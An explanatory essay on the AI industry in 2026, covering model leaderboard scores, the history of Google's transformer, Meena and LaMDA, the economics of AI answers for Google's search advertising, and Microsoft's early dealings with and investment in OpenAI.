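Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs one of the most widely used rankings. Its Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. About 60% of the index comes from tests whose questions or answers are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train models on those tests. The scores below are from November 2026.

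| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | slightly above 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 in the Intelligence Index. The model is also the most expensive to run, at about $27 for each task in the index. OpenAI's models offer the best results at most price levels, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, scored highest among open-weight models in October, with 46 points, 12 behind the overall leader. Anyone can download an open-weight model once its developer releases the files, which Moonshot had not yet done.

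Other rankings put the same companies at the top in a different order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported a similar result for OpenAI's previous model, which scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

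Ordinary users see smaller differences. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic was rated 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The 22-point gap means that voters would choose Anthropic's answer over OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

Google moved up quickly during the autumn. On 27 October, according to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest-scoring models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, eight points behind the leader. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 60, and only one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI scored higher.

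## Why did Google not release a chatbot before OpenAI?

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its researchers had also invented the transformer, the design behind both companies' chatbots. The people involved have offered several explanations for the delay, most of them after ChatGPT had succeeded.

### What the transformer made possible

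The transformer grew out of an effort to improve Google Translate. According to a 2023 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, three Google researchers, Ashish Vaswani, Jakob Uszkoreit and Illia Polosukhin, discussed the idea over lunch in 2017. Language programs at the time read a sentence one word after another, so they made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

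The new design dropped this word-by-word reading and relied on a technique called attention. For each word, the network scores how relevant every other word is and draws on each in proportion to its score. Take "it" in "The dog stayed out of the kennel because it was frightened". The network might give "dog" a weight of 0.7 and "kennel" 0.1. If "frightened" becomes "cramped", the two weights should roughly swap. Llion Jones, another of the inventors, remembers watching the program get such a pair of sentences right.

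A transformer can compare every pair of words in a passage at the same time. The older design read a 1,000-word passage in 1,000 consecutive steps. The original transformer read a passage of any length in six rounds, although each round compared a million pairs of words for a 1,000-word passage. Its largest version took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. Training on a large part of the internet became practical, and the same design also worked for pictures, computer code and proteins.

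Google published the transformer design in June 2017, as IBM had published its work on System R. Google often published such work. In the London Review of Books (2025), Donald MacKenzie finds it astonishing that in 2004 Google published MapReduce, its method of running one program across thousands of computers.

When Geoffrey Hinton asked Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, whether Google regretted the transformer paper, Dean answered "No" (Jacobs 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). Noam Shazeer, one of the paper's authors, thinks Google probably had to see what other companies did with the idea before it understood how big the opportunity was. Blasgen said much the same of IBM and its database papers.

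"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom later left Google. Polosukhin was already planning to leave when the work began. Aidan Gomez, an intern, co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Shazeer started Character.AI, a chatbot company, in 2021 and returned to Google in 2024. Jones was the last to leave, in 2023. Former staff told Bloomberg that ideas had to pass through several layers of management, and Polosukhin said Google would not pursue anything smaller than a billion-dollar business. They had their own startups by then, which gave them some reason to make Google sound slow.

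### Meena and LaMDA

Google used the transformer early on to improve a product it already had, which in Christensen's terms was a sustaining innovation. BERT, its 2018 language model, was built to interpret text rather than write it. From October 2019 it helped Google Search interpret about one in ten English-language queries in the United States.

In January 2020, Google described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. People judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any remark, while a reply about Roger Federer meets both criteria. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best existing chatbots. The test did not check whether the replies were true.

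Google said in its announcement that it was not releasing a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, though it might share the model with researchers in the coming months. This is useful evidence because Google gave the reason almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who led the work on Meena, pressed Google to release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that they wanted to give the chatbot to outside researchers, build it into Google's voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times, at least once saying that the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the two to stay, but they left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

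Google showed LaMDA, Meena's successor, at its developer conference in May 2021. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with Meena's 2.6 billion. Google trained it further on people's ratings of its replies, and it could use a search engine, a calculator and a translator before answering. ChatGPT had none of these tools when it came out. But Google's researchers found that LaMDA was still below human level on safety and on backing up its claims.

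In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, and Google later fired him. That August Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA in an app limited to a few set activities, such as a conversation about dogs. According to *Google*, a summary of an episode of the podcast Acquired, the company's public chatbot that year limited conversations to five turns.

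### What OpenAI did with the same idea

OpenAI started with the published design and kept making it larger.

| Date | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Publishes the transformer | |
| June 2018 | | GPT-1, 117 million parameters |
| October 2018 | BERT, up to 340 million | |
| February 2019 | | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
| January 2020 | Meena, 2.6 billion | Publishes evidence that larger models improve predictably |
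| May–June 2020 | | GPT-3, 175 billion; starts selling access to developers |
| January 2022 | Publishes details of LaMDA, 137 billion | InstructGPT, trained on human feedback |
| April 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion | |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |

GPT-1 learned to predict the next word in several thousand unpublished books, and then needed some extra training for each task. GPT-2 learned from eight million web pages and could attempt tasks without that extra training. OpenAI was cautious too at this point, and held back the full GPT-2 for nine months because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. By mid-2020, however, it was selling access to GPT-3. It had therefore watched customers use a language model for more than two years before it released a chatbot.

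OpenAI did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. It announced the chatbot as a research preview, built on a model that had finished training months earlier. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that some employees had bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. The Atlantic also reported that OpenAI's leaders had hurried the release to pre-empt Anthropic, another startup, which they had heard was building a chatbot.

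### Was Google protecting its advertising?

Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly gives users less reason to click on them. NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) offers this as one possible explanation for Google's delay, along with Christensen's point that a firm can focus so much on its main business that it fails to see what a new product is for. Google's share of the American search market rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, according to NPR.

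In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US government's antitrust case over search that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He cited a 2020 Google study, which found that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. He also noted that Google sped up the launch of its own chatbot, Bard, once Microsoft was about to add OpenAI's technology to its search engine. Arrow would expect a monopolist to behave this way, with little urgency until a rival appears. However, neither finding shows that executives kept Meena or LaMDA back to protect advertising.

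Fear of losing advertising revenue also does not readily explain why Google waited until 2023 to sell access to its language models through its cloud business. OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020, and doing the same would have given Google a new source of income with little immediate risk to search.

Cost also helps explain why Google did not put LaMDA into every search, but it was a poor reason to refuse a public demonstration. John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost about ten times as much as an ordinary search. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that an ordinary search cost about a fifth of a cent, which would make a chatbot's answer about two cents. At that price, answering all 3.3 trillion of the year's searches with a chatbot would have cost an extra $59 billion,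 roughly Alphabet's whole profit for 2022. But a trial in which a million people asked ten questions a day would have cost about $73 million a year.

### Wrong answers under a famous name

Most of the insiders say that Google was afraid of what a chatbot might say. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a recorded talk from Stanford eCorner, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things." In 2024, he told a conference that Google was "too timid to deploy" language models for fear of embarrassment, Benzinga reported.

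Pichai describes the same caution more favourably. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he said Google had not missed the chatbot wave but had chosen to wait because LaMDA was not reliable enough.

These are all recollections, and a company accused of monopoly has reason to prefer looking careful to looking greedy. But Google gave a similar reason when it announced Meena in 2020. CNBC also reported that at a staff meeting two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pichai and Dean told employees the company had more to lose than a startup if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Brin's version is also hard to dismiss as public relations, since he was admitting a mistake.

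Large companies had reason to worry about releasing chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day, after users taught it to post racist messages. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta took down a public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, after three days of criticism for inventing facts. ChatGPT also invented facts, but few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI or expected its answers to be correct.

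### Divided research and doubts about scale

Brin also said that Google "underinvested" after the transformer paper and did not put enough computing power into larger models. He credited OpenAI with a very smart insight and noted that some of its people, such as Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google.

Google's internal rules made it difficult to concentrate computing power on one large model. Shazeer recalls that at Google Brain, the laboratory where much of the transformer work took place, everyone had one credit for computing power and researchers could pool their credits. If a model needed 100 credits, its supporters would have to persuade 100 colleagues to put their own projects aside, while at OpenAI a few managers could decide to build it. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a 2026 interview, Dean somewhat agreed with a former OpenAI executive's view that OpenAI had committed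 everything to one approach while Google gave everyone a quota.

Google's language research was also split among several groups. Brain had its own language models, other Google researchers were working on models that handled images as well as text, and DeepMind had several projects, including a chatbot called Sparrow. Dean called it "stupid" to divide people and computing power this way in a memo that led to the single Gemini project in 2023. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he adds that the groups were also keeping their best ideas separate. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Google had to pool its talent and computing power after ChatGPT.

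Shazeer thinks the credits also made it easier to abandon a failing idea, whereas under Gemini's central control each group has an incentive to report that its work is going well and ask for more chips. Jones said the transformer "sounded mad", and a system that lets a handful of people try such ideas may be better at invention than at building one enormous model.

These problems help to explain how OpenAI got ahead in 2019 and 2020, when GPT-2 and then GPT-3 were much larger than Google's comparable models, but they do not explain the next two years. By April 2022 Google had PaLM, with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. It had also had a capable chatbot for more than a year, but had not decided to release one.

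### Why independent laboratories were not enough

Tamay Besiroglu, who studies trends in AI, was early to compare Google's case with the innovator's dilemma. He pointed out that Google had produced the transformer, and that Google, Meta and Microsoft had long been leaders in AI research, yet newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere led in turning language models into new kinds of product. He saw a parallel with Xerox's small copiers and RCA's transistor radio, though he was speculating after skimming a few papers.

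Besiroglu also noticed that Google's AI labs already had roughly the independence Christensen recommends, and Google still did not release a chatbot first. But DeepMind and Brain were independent only in their research. Unlike Teradyne's separate unit, they could not sell a product under another name to see who wanted it. Like IBM's San Jose researchers, they depended on the product divisions. Their independence also did some harm, because it kept Google's people and computing power divided.

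Dean's account of the delay is the strongest evidence for Christensen's explanation. In the 2025 interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel asked how rivals had got ahead for a time. Dean said that Google had looked at chatbots "from a search perspective". A search engine should be right nearly all the time, and these models often made things up. He said Google had not quite appreciated how useful they could be for things nobody would ask a search engine to do, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text.

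Nick Fox, who runs Google Search, was similarly surprised. He told Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, that people embraced ChatGPT even though it was slow and inaccurate. He still thinks it would have been wrong for Google to release a chatbot sooner. Both men describe what Christensen would recognise as the start of a disruptive innovation. Google misjudged what the product was for, as Seagate did with the 3.5-inch drive.

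Fear of embarrassment and the habit of judging a chatbot as a search engine explain Google's delay from 2020 to 2022 better than a plan to protect advertising does. They reinforced each other, because a company that sees a chatbot only as a poor search engine has little reason to risk its reputation on it. Google's dominance in search probably mattered indirectly, by making it less risky to wait.

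Chance also played a part in the timing. Anthropic, which had no advertising business or famous name to protect, finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for further safety testing. If OpenAI had been as cautious that autumn, Google might still have had time to release a chatbot first.

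## Is AI disrupting Google's search business?

Google responded quickly to ChatGPT. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, according to NPR, and on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, it announced a chatbot called Bard. The launch suggested that Google's earlier caution was partly justified. In the first advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

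### Rebuilding search around AI

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, the next month. The combined laboratory released its first Gemini models that December, and Google renamed Bard after them in February 2024. By late 2026 Gemini 4 ranked just behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

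Google also changed its main product, which is the step Christensen's established firms put off. AI Overviews, short answers that a model writes and Google places above the usual links, reached all American users in May 2024. Some early answers were absurd, including advice to put glue on pizza, and Google limited the feature for a while. By July 2025 two billion people a month were seeing these answers. AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation with a chatbot, opened to all American users in May 2025. Google offers no setting to switch either feature off, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*

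Google has wavered about how far to shift search to AI Mode. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google DeepMind, posted that AI Mode would become the default way to search, but two days later he said he had not meant that it would replace the main search page. In early November 2026 some news sites reported that Google was testing the removal of the AI Mode button. Rijo traces the story to one user, who still had the button on his other machines. Around the same time Google extended advertising in AI Mode to ten more countries, so it does not appear to be retreating from AI Mode.

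Google has also narrowed OpenAI's lead in users considerably. In October 2025, Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Someone who opens an app once a month is included in a monthly count but usually not in a weekly one, so ChatGPT's lead was much larger than the difference between these figures. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In October 2026, Pichai said Gemini had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If that is also a monthly figure, Gemini grew by about half in a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already declared a code red of his own after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025.

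### How a search advertisement earns money

Google auctions its search ads each time somebody searches. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. Google estimates how likely the user is to click on each ad and ranks the ads roughly by the bid multiplied by that probability. Suppose one shoe shop bids $3 and has a 2% chance of a click, while another bids $2 and has a 5% chance. Showing the first ad is worth 6 cents to Google and showing the second is worth 10 cents, so the second shop gets the better place. If the user clicks, that shop pays about $1.20, the lowest bid that would still have matched its rival. Otherwise it pays nothing.

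Google's revenue from these ads is therefore the number of clicks multiplied by the average price of a click. In the third quarter of 2026, clicks were 8% higher than a year earlier and the average price was 4% higher, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together, these increases give growth of 12%, which matches the growth in search revenue. The clicks include those on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app store, so they are only an approximate measure of search.

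Most searches earn Google nothing. In 2020 the company said that about 80% showed no ads at the top of the page. Nobody pays to advertise beside a question about the height of Mount Everest, so answering it directly costs Google only the computing. Its search revenue comes from queries about things people buy, such as insurance, hotels or shoes.

An AI answer can earn less from such a question because it leaves less room for ads, and a user who already has the answer has less need to click. But people tend to write longer questions to a chatbot, which give advertisers more information about what the person wants and could make each click worth more. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 searches about running shoes.

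| | Ordinary results | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on the page | 4 | 1 |
| Searches that lead to a click on an ad | 60 | 30 |
| Average price of a click | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Revenue from 1,000 searches | $90 | $60 |

If 200 of the 1,000 searches move to AI answers, revenue drops from $90 to $84. If people also like the answers and search 15% more, with one in five searches still going to AI, revenue rises to $96.60, about 7% more than at the start. Total revenue has then grown while revenue per search has fallen, so an optimist and a pessimist could both cite the same accounts.

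The example leaves out the searches Google would have lost. If the 200 people would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, Google should compare the $84 with the $72 it would have earned from the remaining 800. Gilbert and Newbery described this motive for pre-emption, which can justify a product that earns less than the old one. In Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026), Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said that Google was cannibalising its own product, "but they have to because if they don't, somebody else will".

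Computing cost has become a smaller part of the problem since 2023. Pichai said in October 2024 that Google had cut the cost of an AI answer in search by more than 90% in 18 months.

Direct evidence on clicks is limited. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in about 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, points out that Pew measured clicks to websites, not Google's advertising revenue. The two groups of searches also differed, because Google tends to show summaries for questions a paragraph can answer, which would probably have drawn fewer clicks anyway.

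Google said repeatedly in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as those without. But on its October 2026 earnings call, the company said that AI Mode queries were on average three times as long as traditional searches and earned less for now, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026).

### The third quarter of 2026

That call followed results that alarmed investors. In the three months to 30 September, Alphabet's revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.6 billion, and its operating income rose 30%. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, more than doubled its revenue and accounted for about 60% of Alphabet's revenue growth. Search revenue grew 12% to $63.35 billion, below the 15% growth analysts had expected.

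| Quarter | Growth in search revenue over a year | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 15% | $24.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 17% | $27.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | $35.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17% | $44.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% | $51.4 billion |

The last column covers purchases such as data centres, servers and chips. In the third quarter Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on them, while its business generated $42.3 billion in cash. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $9.1 billion. It was the second negative quarter in a row (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. The next day its main class of shares fell 12.6%, the largest one-day fall since they began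 trading in 2004, and the company lost about $482 billion in market value.

The fall in Alphabet's share price is weak evidence that chatbots are hurting search, because investors received two pieces of bad news at once. The Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) links the fall to both weak growth and doubts about whether the spending on AI will pay off. Much of that spending is for the cloud business, which doesn't depend on people clicking on search ads. Cash flow also suffered from a swing of about $21 billion in items such as inventory and unpaid bills, so it could have been negative that quarter even if the search business were healthy.

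The slowdown in search is more relevant, but most of it has ordinary explanations. Growth fell by five percentage points between the second and third quarters. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that it fell by only three points after adjusting for exchange rates, and they attributed two of those to a comparison with a stronger quarter in 2025. That leaves about one point for everything else, including AI. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the analysts, Google had indicated that the move to AI Overviews was a small drag on revenue. The analysts thought the drag was probably larger outside the United States, where Google was only beginning to put ads in the summaries. The bank was recommending the shares at the time, so its analysis may be somewhat favorable to Google.

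Google's results look worse when compared with the previous quarter's. Search revenue was $63.3 billion in the second quarter, according to the trade site PPC Land, so it hardly grew in the third. Between the same two quarters of 2025, it grew by about 4%.

Pichai also said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in the previous five years. This counts against the idea that people are abandoning Google for chatbots, but combined with the slower revenue growth, it suggests that the average search earns less than it did. Outsiders can't calculate the size of any fall, because Google does not regularly publish the number of searches and may count a conversation in AI Mode as several.

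Search was not shrinking in 2026, and the division that includes search and YouTube had an operating margin of about 41%. Christensen, though, did not expect a leader's results to worsen early in a disruption. The department stores in his example earned more on their floor space after they left hardware to the discounters. Google's good results are therefore compatible with early-stage disruption, and the more important question is whether it is giving up any part of its market.

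### Is it disruption in Christensen's sense?

ChatGPT's early history fits Christensen's account well. The chatbot was a poor search engine in 2022, but many of its first users wanted help with things they would never have typed into Google, which gave it what he called a new-market foothold.

ChatGPT use then shifted towards the kinds of requests people make of Google. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them employed by OpenAI, classified a large sample of consumer messages. Requests for information, the messages closest to web searches, rose from 14% of all messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while requests for help with writing fell from 36% to 24%. Because total messages were growing fast, the number of search-like requests grew several times over.

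Chatbots also threaten the way Google makes money. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has argued that Google's ad auction works because users choose among several results, some of which are ads. An assistant that picks one answer removes that choice. In January 2023 he reviewed the five largest American technology companies and thought AI might be disruptive for Google but would mostly help the existing businesses of the other four.

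MarketWatch reports that investors worry software agents will do most of people's web browsing and shopping. An agent buying running shoes has no reason to click on an advertisement. In Christensen's terms, this would be AI's move upmarket, from answering questions that earn Google nothing to handling the purchases whose advertising pays for the rest of its business.

Jason Cohen, who founded the web-hosting company WP Engine, disagrees and regards AI as a sustaining innovation, one that favours companies which already have users, data and cash. Thompson's analysis of the other four large companies is similar. The Christensen Institute, a think tank that Christensen helped found, repeats his point that no technology is disruptive in itself, because the effect depends on how a firm uses it.

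Google fits Cohen's description closely. It can put a new model in front of billions of people through Search, the Chrome browser and Android phones, and it designs its own AI chips. It also has a stake in Anthropic, a rival. Tom Davenport of Babson College told Marketplace that Google was in a much better position than Anthropic or OpenAI because of its search revenue, and that it had always been good at making money from new features.

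The two sides disagree partly because they have different customers in mind. People use Google's search engine for free, and advertisers provide almost all of its revenue. For users, a direct answer is a better version of what they have always wanted from search, which makes AI a sustaining innovation. For advertisers, a page with one ad and half the clicks is a worse product. Christensen and Bower found that firms invest in what their paying customers want, which suggests that Google would have favoured its advertisers and kept the old page of links.

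The best argument against calling AI disruptive for Google is that the company fought for searches that earn it little. Christensen's mechanism depends on the leader having no good reason to fight. Google put AI answers at the top of ordinary searches, including many that earned it nothing, and accepted lower revenue from AI Mode to keep users. It could easily have behaved like Christensen's department stores, leaving questions about homework, recipes and health to the chatbots because they earn little, and defending searches for insurance and hotels.

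Google's problem looks more like the one Arrow described than the one Christensen described. Google understands the new product, has a good version of it, and is replacing its old profits with smaller ones. Such a firm can lose a lot of money even if it keeps its customers. Christensen's account would fit better if other companies ended up providing the shopping agents while Google held back its own to protect its ads.

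### What a court decided about chatbots

Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in an American antitrust case in 2024, considered how far chatbots compete with search when he chose the remedy in 2025. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome, but on 2 September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with rivals that qualify. He let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine.

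Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." No witness at the first trial, in 2023, had described chatbots as a threat to search in the near future, but two years later chatbots dominated the hearing. Mehta interfered less partly because he thought the AI companies had more money and better technology for competing with Google than any traditional search company in decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft. He also found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines.

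Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, told the court in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time in 22 years, and he blamed AI. Alphabet's shares lost more than 7% that day. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple's devices. Apple had a stake in the case because Google was paying it about $20 billion a year to be Safari's default search engine, and those payments were more likely to survive if the search market looked competitive.

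Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI had asked to use Google's search results and Google had refused. He said ChatGPT was still years away from answering 80% of users' questions with OpenAI's own search technology. A good index of the web is a complementary asset, something a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, and in 2025 Google had the best one. Mehta let Google keep Chrome, partly because chatbots were competing with Google, but he ordered the company to share part of its index, which made the index less of a protection against chatbots.

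### Which figures would decide it

The most useful number is how much a search in AI Mode earns compared with an ordinary search. Google says the gap is temporary and has been expanding ads in AI answers worldwide. If the gap has closed by 2028, say, the results for the third quarter of 2026 will look like a cost of the transition to AI search. If AI Mode takes a growing share of searches and still earns much less, Google will have lost part of its income even though it kept its users.

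Total growth in search revenue will be hard to interpret for a while. The next two quarters will be compared with year-earlier quarters that grew 17% and 19%, so growth could slow again even if nothing new goes wrong. The third quarter of 2027 should be a clearer test because it will be compared with the weak summer of 2026. If growth then stays near 12% or falls further, after adjusting for exchange rates, a strong year-earlier quarter could not be the explanation.

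Clicks and prices are worth watching separately because Google could lose all but its most valuable advertisers and still keep revenue rising for some time by charging more for fewer clicks. Paid clicks grew 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but only 8% in the third quarter, while the price of a click rose 4% in both periods. Falling clicks and rising prices would be the closest parallel in search to department stores' retreat into cosmetics.

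The other half of the evidence will come from OpenAI, which began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Large advertising revenue there would show that advertisers have an alternative to Google, a threat its search business has rarely faced. It would also show that ads can work inside a chatbot's answers, which could help Google because it has far more advertisers ready to buy them.

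## Why did Microsoft rely on OpenAI for its AI?

Google developed its AI in its own laboratories and was slow to release it. Microsoft also had a large research division, but it relied on OpenAI, a startup, for its most important models and had them in its search engine within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Outsiders know much of the story only because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft. He accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's mission as a non-profit. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

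GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents. Musk's side chose which ones to file, so the record is incomplete. The old emails are still better evidence than the testimony, because the people who wrote them did not know how the investment would turn out.

### Doubts in 2017 and 2018

Microsoft first wanted OpenAI as a customer for Azure, its cloud service. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Amazon's cloud business was among the donors, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" Amazon was then selling OpenAI $50 million of computing power for $10 million. Microsoft won the account in 2016 by selling OpenAI $60 million of computing power for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

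OpenAI used up its allowance quickly. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, for a program that played the five-on-five video game Dota 2. He said OpenAI could pay for only part of it. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure but refused to "take a complete bath" on the deal. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google for that project.

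Microsoft's executives kept arguing about OpenAI until January 2018. Nadella wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of chips. Another executive said he was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal.

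Microsoft hesitated to drop OpenAI mainly because of Amazon. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon, criticise Azure in public and then share "some big new innovation" with Microsoft's competitors.

This resembles the process that Christensen and Bower described, in which middle managers don't sponsor projects without known buyers. But the executives were not obviously wrong. The Dota program beat the world champions in 2019 and never became a product. OpenAI published GPT-1, the first of the models that made it valuable, in June 2018, five months after this exchange ended.

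### The first billion

In 2019 OpenAI created a company under its non-profit to take money from investors, whose returns it capped. That July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider and received a licence to sell its technology.

Scott had changed his mind because of Google. In a June 2019 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, he wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked at how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal. Microsoft had declined to spend a few hundred million dollars on OpenAI when the research seemed merely interesting, but spent a billion after Google began to look like a threat. Economists who stress competition would expect that change more readily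 than Christensen would.

Gates disagreed with the plan and, according to Nadella's deposition, was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". Microsoft could realistically have done so. Its researchers had invented ResNet in 2015, and in February 2020 they announced a language model with 17 billion parameters, the largest anyone had published. Three months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was ten times larger, but in October 2021 Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia announced a model three times larger still. Nadella said he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on transformers and large language models looked more promising than other approaches at the time.

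Hood thought the cap on investors' returns was so high that it hardly constrained anyone. But she expected that if OpenAI succeeded, its spending on Azure would be worth far more to Microsoft than a capped share of its profits.

The investment also gave Microsoft a veto over important decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, because these needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let it build the model itself into its products, while other companies could only send requests to OpenAI's service. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but it did not disclose this until 2023.

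### Nadella's IBM email

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Microsoft kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers. Rivals built compatible machines, customers came to care more about Microsoft's software than about who made the computer, and IBM left the PC business in 2005.

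The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* treats the email as proof that Nadella invested because he thought Microsoft would otherwise become irrelevant. The comparison to IBM suggests a slightly different worry, since IBM went wrong by depending on a supplier it didn't control, and Microsoft was about to depend on OpenAI much more heavily.

Nadella testified in court in May 2026 that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, GeekWire reported. Splitting the chips would have left each team with a smaller model, the same problem that Google's system of computing credits caused. Microsoft therefore diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI. Nadella said the company was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he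 wanted rights to whatever OpenAI produced and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own expertise.

Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that OpenAI's main goal in 2022 was to reach $100 million in revenue, because Altman had told staff that Microsoft required it before investing again. ChatGPT's success made that target look modest. In January 2023 Microsoft announced the investment, which brought its total commitment to about $13 billion.

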